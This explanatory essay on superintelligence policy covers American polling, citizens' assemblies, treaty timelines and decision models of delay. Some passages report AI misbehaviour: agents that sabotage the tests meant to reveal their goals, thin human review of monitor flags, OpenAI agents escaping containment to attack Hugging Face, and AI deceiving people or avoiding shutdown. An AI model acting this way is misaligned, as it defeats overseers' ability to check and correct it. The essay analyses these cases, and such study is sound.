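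### What Americans tell pollsters

Campaigners most often quote the poll finding that 64 per cent of respondents opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned "enormous benefits", "extreme risks" and the view of many AI researchers that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks.

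Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64 per cent into the 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and the 34 per cent who would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only the 34 per cent hold something like the statement's position. Another 16 per cent were happy for development to go ahead through normal business processes or faster. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible. Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but he could reach that number only by counting everyone else.

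The Institute campaigns for a prohibition, so polls by others are useful as a check:

- Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74 per cent of adults thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year earlier.
- In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.
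- YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), they tended to want slower development, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.
- Public First asked 2,064 adults on 13–15 September about pausing AI development to reduce the risks. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the result as 48 per cent for a pause, 31 per cent for continuing and 22 per cent who did not know.
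- Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's bill, which 68 per cent supported and 25 per cent opposed, Common Dreams reported.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported in October that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Support for a pause was 20 points higher in one September poll than in another. This may be partly because one poll asked only about a pause, while the other asked about a bill that would also set up a regulator.

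### How much the wording matters

The clearest evidence that wording drives the answers comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In June, this think tank made 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | For the former | For the latter | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
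| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Both figures come from the same people on the same day, so an advocate of a ban could quote the 63 per cent and an opponent the 21 per cent. The ban would have stopped every system more powerful than today's until research had proved it safe, so it went further than a ban on superintelligence. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. However, respondents saw that statement without a competing policy, and people readily agree with statements that sound reasonable.

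Support for the same ban varied widely with the alternative offered. A ban on local data centres had 57 per cent support when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but only 38 per cent when it was data centres with safety requirements.

Some results are much less sensitive to wording. No majority in any of these polls wanted developers left alone, whatever the alternative. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, a majority rejected each of five versions of the argument that America must build powerful AI before China does, according to Vox. The CBS News results suggest that this argument has more support now. Altogether, the polls are good evidence that most Americans want stronger limits on AI, but they don't reliably show which limits. Americans may favour licensing, since 68 per cent of respondents in the June survey preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to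 a lighter approach.

### Whether people know enough

Most people have had little reason to study superintelligence, but opposition to it does not seem to come mainly from ignorance. Bryson Gillette quizzed people about what AI can already do. Of those with high scores, 72 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of those with low scores.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two of the abilities in the quiz were deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down. Respondents earned points for believing that AI could already do these things, and that belief is an obvious reason to be wary. People who work in AI held quite different views, with 52 per cent supporting unrestricted development. Low scorers may also have answered carelessly. An immediate pause was one of their favourite policies, yet 39 per cent of them also supported unrestricted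 development.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* offers a better reply to the objection. It separates technical diagnosis, which needs experts, from the question of how much risk a society will accept for which benefits. Patients make similar choices about operations they could never perform. But they need an honest account of the risks, and experts disagree about the risks of superintelligence.

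Deliberative polls are meant to give ordinary people such an account. Organisers survey a sample of the public, let its members discuss balanced information in small groups, and then survey them again alongside a control group that did not take part. James Fishkin, who devised the method in 1988, told democracy.community that it overcomes "rational ignorance", which arises because a voter among millions has little reason to study an issue. Participants have more reason to study it because one voice in a group of ten can make a difference.

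Researchers have already used the method for questions about AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, health care and housing, so their answers are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence. The same lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum about AI agents, held with six companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

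Citizens' assemblies go further and write proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI in November 2025, drawing on a survey of 734 residents. A year later, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries finished three months of work on strengthening democracy, with AI as one topic among several. Their 23 recommendations will inform the European Commission's work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The panel met the condition about weighing reasons but not the one about a binding outcome, because the Commission does not have to follow the recommendations.

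### A test for "strong public buy-in"

The *Statement on Superintelligence* does not specify whose support would count as "strong public buy-in", how much would be needed, or who would measure it. The figures for public support above all come from Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's people. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the statement's two conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever.

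Supporters can answer that laws often start from a vague standard, which legislators and courts then make precise. A workable test might set the question and the required majority in advance. An independent body could then ask random samples of people in many countries, and count only the answers they gave after hearing both sides. Somebody would still have to choose the countries and the majority, which would itself require a collective decision.

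If developing superintelligence needs strong public support, prohibiting it presumably should too. If the threshold were two-thirds, the 16 per cent of Americans who were happy for superhuman AI to go ahead would fall far short. Sanders and Casar's bill would narrowly meet it with 68 per cent, and the Institute's own 64 per cent would narrowly miss it. The ban that 21 per cent preferred to mandatory standards would also fall far short.

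## The argument for deciding in advance

A group can only decide about superintelligence before events settle the matter. Some people conclude that societies should start now, before anyone knows when such systems will arrive. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI may surpass human abilities within a period that matters for policy.
2. Once it does, people's power to choose may shrink.
3. Collective decisions take years.
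4. No clear signal will arrive in time to start then.
5. A considered choice made now is likely to be better than whatever happens by default.

Societies should therefore start deciding now. This conclusion is about when to decide, so it does not favour a ban over any other option. A serious chance that the first two premises are true is enough to support it, just as a town builds flood defences without knowing that the river will flood.

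### How soon is soon enough

The forecasts for late 2026 give the first premise reasonable support, since the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 is well above zero. But the premise does not depend on the shortest forecasts. Stuart Russell has compared AI to an alien fleet that is known to be arriving in thirty years. People would start planning at once rather than wait until the ships were closer.

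A reader of the essay that retells this comparison objected that nobody prepares for aliens until someone has seen a spaceship. Nobody has seen a superintelligence either, so Russell's example assumes more certainty than anyone has. But several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build one.

If AI could not surpass people before 2100, most of the argument's urgency would disappear, though inexpensive preparation, such as research into how people could control such systems, might still be worthwhile. For dates between now and then, the urgency depends on how long a decision takes. If a treaty takes 25 years, there is little time even if AI would not surpass people until 2047.

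### How people could lose the power to choose

An early version of the second premise came from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that people can lose control of a machine less intelligent than they are because it is faster. Drivers who know how to brake can still hit a wall if they react too late. Wiener thought people could probably understand anything a machine did eventually, but perhaps only long after it had finished, when criticism would be useless.

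Wiener also saw that an off switch is not enough, because operators who can stop a machine may not know that they should. Similarly, people with ataxia may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody will buy the bottles.

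In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply this idea to whole societies. They imagine a century of technological change squeezed into ten years while people think no faster than before. It would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If the twentieth century had gone ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course.

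Dependence on AI could also reduce people's power to choose. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies are handing over to AI agents first the work of AI research, then the checking of that work, and finally the decisions. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week. Staff read about 50 of these, which is at most about one in a million of all records, flagged or not. Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person, so a company that wants to move faster has a reason to stop involving people.

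Pistillo and colleagues fear that a company could unknowingly put a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, in charge of research. Such a system could pass its goals on to its successors and sabotage the tests that would have revealed them. Each generation would be more capable than the last, so the problem would become more serious and harder to find.

Even if humans kept control of AI, most people might lose their say. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a summit in Barbados in November that power was moving from governments to a few companies and individuals. He called this "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

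Critics of the second premise can answer that the transfer may be gradual and reversible, and the findings at AI companies partly support them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies have handed over less of the decision-making to AI than of any other part of the work. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model, and a company that regretted letting AI approve experiments could give the job back to its staff.

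But gradual changes can be hard to reverse. After a few years, the staff might no longer understand the research well enough to take it back, and a company that slowed down to let them catch up could fall behind its rivals. Each task handed over makes reversal harder. If reversal nevertheless stayed fairly easy, governments would face no deadline for deciding and could regulate AI as they do most technologies, by correcting mistakes as they appeared. They would still need to identify in advance the few steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to copy.

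### How long collective decisions take

Four well-known agreements give some idea of how long such agreements take. The table counts the time from an early formal proposal to the date each became law, then shows when a proposal made in December 2026 would become law at the same pace. The year 2028 represents the short timelines, and 2040 is the year by which Ege Erdil gives even odds of full automation.

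| Agreement | Proposed | In force | Time taken | Same pace from December 2026 | Ready by 2028? | Ready by 2040? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2021, by the European Commission | 2024 | Just over 3 years | 2030 | No | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 1983, by Nordic countries | 1989 | Just under 6 years | 2032 | No | Yes |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958, by Ireland | 1970 | Over 11 years | 2038 | No | Yes |
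| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972, by the Soviet Union and its allies | 1997 | 25 years | 2052 | No | No |

The starting dates are debatable. Counting the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980, when a working group on it first met, would cut its time to about 17 years. The table also leaves out every proposal that never became law, so it makes agreement look easier than it is. Even the quickest of the four would have come too late for a short timeline, and it needed approval from only one bloc, which has its own parliament.

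More capable AI might not shorten these times much. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians serve terms of several years and that people learn slowly. Chan and colleagues therefore want measures prepared in advance that governments can activate as evidence comes in.

Governments can act much faster in an emergency. The Chernobyl nuclear accident happened in April 1986, and by October a new convention required states to notify one another of such accidents. The American government also acted quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, recounted in Persuasion that by late June the Trump administration had set up voluntary reviews of new models, and its use of export controls had forced Anthropic to disable both Mythos and a scaled-back version called Fable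 5.

These examples show that a government can act within weeks, but all of them relied on earlier work. The Chernobyl convention drew on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before, and it committed states only to sharing information. The American export controls used existing powers against one company. Nobody has prepared a treaty on superintelligence with agreed definitions and a way to check compliance.

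A crisis might therefore shorten the last stage of a decision without shortening the preparation. Someone who rejects the third premise because emergencies speed up politics still has good reason to want drafts, experts and legal powers ready before an emergency.

### Smoke without an alarm

The fourth premise comes mainly from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, only 10 per cent responded.

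Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish more than wasting their time. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since alarms are usually false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicts that AI will produce plenty of evidence, like the smoke, but never a shared signal, like the alarm. After each success, somebody will be able to argue that the task was easier than it looked, as many people did when a computer won at chess.

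He adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers.

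The historical cases are less convincing than they sound, because Yudkowsky chose breakthroughs that surprised people. He admits that others said "fifty years" and were right. He argues that both groups felt equally sure, so an expert's feeling that something is far away is little evidence that it is.

Events since 2017 mostly fit his prediction. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* suggests that AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI reached that standard in 2025, and the disagreement continued. In November 2026, after the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Alexandr Wang's essay, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that action on AI "can't wait until 2027". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk at all of superintelligence coming, Common Dreams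 reported.

### Whether 2026 was the alarm

An alarm in Yudkowsky's sense differs from a warning shot, which is an incident that reveals a danger, such as an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory. There were many warning shots in 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In September, *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real harm.

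Over 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits on superintelligence, according to Miotti. Guterres asked states to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

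But The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta still wanted to press ahead at full speed, and that the agreement American executives signed with Trump in September relied mainly on self-regulation. Yudkowsky would probably call this an example of his "law of continued failure", the idea that an institution that has ignored an obvious danger will not suddenly become competent after the next shock. This is too pessimistic as a general law, since politicians in 2026 took up proposals that few would have considered a few years earlier, though they have not yet turned them into binding international limits.

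If the incidents of 2026 were a real alarm, the fourth premise is false, but the case for starting now is stronger because the signal has already come. Miotti reached this conclusion in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) and urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

People could also create an alarm for AI. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that we leave a building when a fire alarm rings partly because we have practised since childhood. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI having automated half the work of machine learning researchers.

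This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's "never", but it depends heavily on how progress is measured. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adopts, so by that measure its researchers passed the halfway point some time ago. By Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research AI leads, they were still well short of it in August. Governments would have to choose the measure before anyone knew whom it would favour. They would also need the data, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report to a common standard. If all this worked, societies could wait for the trigger before acting, but they would have to decide on the trigger and the response beforehand.

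### Why the default may be worse

People who accept the first four premises could still think that a deliberate choice would lead to no better an outcome than making no choice. Miotti's case for a treaty is the most forceful answer. He argues that, by default, a handful of companies will race to build systems that nobody knows how to control, and that even if one company found a safe method, nothing would stop another from going ahead without it. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international ban, which members would enforce against outsiders with sanctions and export controls.

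Miotti also argues for hurrying because attempts to build superintelligence may become harder to detect. Today they would require enormous data centres and chips from very few suppliers, so it would be possible to monitor them. Within a few years, better algorithms and smaller hardware might allow groups to build it without being found. This is a reason to prepare monitoring soon, even if one doubts his claim that a prohibition is the only solution. That claim depends on there being no technical method of control in sight, which many people at the AI companies would dispute.

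Countries also have a reason to bargain early. Neither the United States nor China yet knows which of them would develop superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of having everything. The average share is the same, but the first fifth would already provide most of what a country wants. The two could therefore agree to share the benefits, but they would need to do so before either wins, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share.

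AI researchers have a similar opportunity. They can refuse to work for reckless companies, but only as long as the companies need them.

The most serious objection to the fifth premise is that early choices can make mistakes hard to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that the last major treaty on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for almost 60 years, which is why they want to influence the next one. But a bad treaty on AI might last just as long. Yudkowsky's examples strengthen this objection, because if Wilbur Wright could not foresee flight two years before it happened, a parliament is unlikely to foresee superintelligence well enough to write permanent rules for it.

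Legislators can reduce this danger by giving a law an expiry date or requiring regular reviews. Failing to decide in advance can also lock in mistakes, perhaps more firmly, since a country can withdraw from a treaty but might be unable to recall a system that had escaped human control. Neither point shows that a particular government would choose well. If governments are likely to choose badly, the more modest course is to collect information, prevent only irreversible steps, and leave the larger choice open.

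### Leaving it to better-informed successors

Deciding now for people in 2035 can seem presumptuous, because they will know much more about AI than people do today and may have far better advisers. The boldest version of this objection is that the only thing worth working on today is giving a superintelligence the right goals, because with them it could solve nearly every other problem, and with the wrong ones it would make other preparations pointless.

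MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, for example, there is little point in spending much more on the search by hand. They also expect AI to help groups reach decisions. Two rival governments could let AI negotiators exchange secrets, report only the final deal and delete everything else. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

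Their main reply is that some dangers will come before superintelligence can help. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and would then control the superintelligence that could otherwise have restored the balance of power. Leaders may also ignore good advice, as they do now when they choose advisers for loyalty. And the quality of the advice depends on earlier decisions about who can use the systems and whether developers train them to flatter.

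Successors can decide only if the people before them keep the options open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree to a temporary ban on sending probes to settle other star systems, so that people could first use superintelligence to work out how to govern such settlement. The same reasoning might support a temporary halt to developing superintelligence, but that would also delay the advice people hoped to get from it.

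MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the opposite policy, speeding up improvements in algorithms now. That would leave fewer to find later, so an intelligence explosion might start sooner but proceed more slowly, giving people more time to respond. Anyone who wants to leave decisions to better-informed people later therefore has to choose now between delaying AI, which keeps more options open for those people, and speeding it up, which could bring them help sooner.

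## Whether to act early or wait for evidence

People who put off a decision about AI hope to know more when they make it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this can go wrong. People can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Around 1900, for example, a government could have decided how cars would fit into its towns at little expense, but hardly anyone foresaw the smog and sprawl. These problems are now well known, but getting rid of them would mean rebuilding cities.

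Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this dilemma. He advised people to favour decisions that let them discover mistakes early and correct them easily. This advice is hard to apply to superintelligence, because its worst failure might be impossible to correct.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can advance suddenly, before researchers have gathered much evidence about the risks. Governments that act on weak evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may have no time left to prepare. Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, which comes from people's growing dependence on a technology, the evidence dilemma can arise before anyone depends on a system, for instance if a company privately develops one with dangerous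 abilities.

### Which mistake is permanent?

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied how an authority should decide whether to develop a piece of wild land when development is irreversible. The authority can still build later if it preserves the land, but it cannot restore the wilderness once it builds. Arrow and Fisher showed that an authority that expects to learn more should be more reluctant to build than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, even if it is not averse to risk. This extra caution reflects a form of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

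A ban on superintelligence can have permanent effects, even if it resembles preserving land rather than developing it. For example, people could die of diseases that a superintelligence would have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists other ways a pause could do lasting damage. It might become permanent without anyone intending it, or require a system of control that pushed societies towards totalitarianism. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI abilities jumped dangerously when it ended. Pausing too early might also make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.

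Neither choice is therefore fully reversible. But the harm from a mistaken pause builds up gradually, so people have some chance to notice it and end the pause, whereas a disastrous system might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose a group can build a superintelligent system now, never build it, or wait and test it first. A safe system is worth 100 and a disastrous one −1,000. Let *p* be the chance that the system is disastrous. Waiting costs 15, and if the system is dangerous, the tests reveal this with probability *d*. The group then builds nothing, which is worth 0 apart from the cost of the wait. If the tests find no danger, it builds. The three choices have these expected values:

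- Build now: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*
- Never build: 0
- Wait: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*(1 − *d*) − 15 = 85 − 1,100*p* + 1,000*pd*

Never building beats building now if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. Waiting beats building now if 1,000*pd* is greater than 15. This means *p* must be above 1.5 per cent if tests are perfect (*d* = 1), or above 7.5 per cent if they find one danger in five (*d* = 0.2).

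The best of the three choices also depends on what waiting costs:

| Cost of waiting | Dangers the tests find | Build now if *p* is | Wait if *p* is | Never build if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Below 0.5% | 0.5–95% | Above 95% |
| 5 | One in five | Below 2.5% | 2.5–10.6% | Above 10.6% |
| 15 | All | Below 1.5% | 1.5–85% | Above 85% |
| 15 | One in five | Below 7.5% | 7.5–9.4% | Above 9.4% |
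| 50 | All | Below 5% | 5–50% | Above 50% |
| 50 | One in five | Below 9.1% | Never the best choice | Above 9.1% |

Waiting is the best choice across a very wide range of risks when the tests are good, even if waiting is expensive, but that range shrinks or disappears when the tests are poor. At a cost of 15, if the tests find less than 16.5 per cent of dangers, the group should either build at once or not build at all.

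Delay is therefore worthwhile only for what people learn or prepare during it. Preparation can be worth slightly more than discovery. If engineers used the delay to turn a fifth of would-be disasters into successes, each disaster averted this way would gain the group 1,100 rather than 1,000, because the group would end up with a working system instead of none. Waiting would then be better than building now at any *p* above 6.8 per cent.

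The risk of waiting can also change over time. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, models two states that would both prefer restraint if each could trust the other. As AGI seems to get closer, less time remains to punish a state that cheats, so monitoring deters less cheating. A government that hopes for an agreement on restraint may therefore lose its chance of one by waiting for better evidence.

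### What economists have calculated

The payoffs in the example are invented, and economists have tried to derive more realistic ones. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy in which many sectors can adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might cause a disaster. Society learns about the danger over time, and some sectors that adopt the technology cannot switch back. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as the technology comes to look safer. If the possible damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly, because it would do more harm. They also find that businesses adopt too quickly when others bear part of the damage.

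These results support a gradual spread of AI through hospitals, banks and power companies. They are less useful for judging a single system that could cause a disaster before most sectors have adopted AI.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. If people value every doubling of their consumption equally, however rich they already are, society should use the AI for about 40 years. By then, consumption would have grown about 55-fold and the chance of extinction would have reached about one in three. If extra consumption matters much less to people as they get richer, the acceptable risk falls sharply. Bostrom notes that it rises greatly again if the AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

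The one-in-three figure is best read as a reason to doubt the first assumption, since few people would stake everybody's life on becoming 55 times as rich. Longer life is a more serious reason to take risks, because people would be weighing possible deaths from AI against deaths it could prevent.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) compares, for humanity as a whole, the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the continuing risk of catastrophe from other causes. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. For example, if a year's research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90 to 91 per cent, a proportional gain of 1.1 per cent, waiting that year is worthwhile as long as the background risk is below 1.1 per cent a year. Binder was surprised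 by how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom's paper makes the strongest case that delaying superintelligence would lead to deaths it might have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that cured diseases and reversed ageing might save most of them. Bostrom thinks building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make.

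In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then increases life expectancy unless the risk that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent. As in the worked example, the break-even risk is the gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from failure. Success gains 1,360 years and failure loses 40, so the break-even risk is 1,360 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would fall to one in three.

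The 97 per cent applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. In this version, when the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about two percentage points. The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very slow research makes waiting pointless and very fast research soon makes it unnecessary. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

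The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay, because it assumes that people face the same risk of death every year. If people have 40 years left on average, this means that one in 40 dies each year. That is about 200 million people, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today would survive a delay of a few years and could still benefit. At the real death rate, a year's delay would have to cut a 20 per cent risk by only about half a percentage point to be worthwhile.

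Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months after AGI is developed, because researchers can then study the actual system instead of weaker ones and use it to help with their research. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

The advice to pause late depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes without demonstrating. It also requires developers to keep a dangerous system contained while they study it. OpenAI failed to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a late pause could start with a system that is already out of control.

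In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes a late delay as a fallback if there is no global pause. The companies most concerned about safety would stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead over their rivals, perhaps two or six months, to make sure the system's goals matched human intentions. Alexander calls this plan dangerous and thinks a global pause, preferably lasting decades, gives people the best chance of survival. The longer pause would allow far more time for research, but on Bostrom's assumptions much of that research would be less productive because researchers would not have the final system to study.

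Bostrom's calculations count only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, the loss from extinction includes every life that might have followed, and the loss from a few years' delay is very small by comparison. Bostrom showed in 2003 that on this view even a very long delay can be best if it reduces the risk of extinction. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he tells readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he has left out other important factors. These caveats did not reassure the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full Speed Ahead*, he reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

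Even among people alive today, the best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little time to wait for a safer launch, while a healthy child can wait for decades. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off generally favours an earlier date. But an early launch would put everyone at risk, including the child, who could get most of the benefit from a later, safer one.

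### The precautionary principle

Many people feel that nobody should gamble with everyone's lives, whatever the calculations show. The precautionary principle turns this feeling into a rule. Its mild version, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version requires anyone who proposes a risky activity to show that it is safe before going ahead.

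The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Refusing to approve a new drug, for example, protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives clear guidance because they notice some risks and overlook others. Applied to superintelligence, the principle forbids building it, because it might kill everyone, and also forbids banning it, because people might die whom it could have saved.

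Sunstein does not object to the mild version, and he accepts special precautions against catastrophes. A principle limited to catastrophic and irreversible harm would rule out a reckless launch without treating every possible drawback of a ban as equally important. But Bostrom points out that superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, so in some cases somebody would still have to judge which danger is greater.

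National leaders must also decide whose catastrophe counts. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone, such as the badness of suffering, and reasons that come from a particular role or relationship. A president has duties to the country's own citizens as well as a reason to avoid disaster for humanity, and no argument can remove the conflict between them. A gamble that seemed acceptable for national advantage would also endanger billions of people who could gain nothing from that advantage.

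### Choosing without probabilities

Estimates of *p* range from almost nothing to near certainty, so a group might reasonably refuse to use any of them. It could still compare regrets, meaning how much worse each choice would turn out than the best choice for the world as it really is. With the payoffs from the worked example and a waiting cost of 15, the regrets are:

| Choice | Regret if the system is safe | Regret if it is dangerous |
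|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wait, with tests that find every danger | 15 | 15 |
| Wait, with tests that find one danger in five | 15 | 815 on average |
| Never build | 100 | 0 |

A group that wants to keep its largest possible regret as small as it can should wait if its tests are perfect, and should never build if they find only one danger in five. Waiting is the best choice by this standard only if the tests find more than 91.5 per cent of dangers. So people need to know how good their tests are even if they cannot say how dangerous superintelligence is.

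Real strategies are harder to compare because each works well in some circumstances and badly in others. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, a race for strategic advantage and a global moratorium. It finds that cooperation works best if there is plenty of time and AI is fairly easy to keep safe, while racing becomes more viable if time is short or safety is moderately difficult.

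Several RAND researchers therefore recommend measures that would help in most circumstances. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six possible strategies and end with several "no-regret steps" that could serve as a foundation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller said that most of their argument does not depend on a particular definition of AGI.

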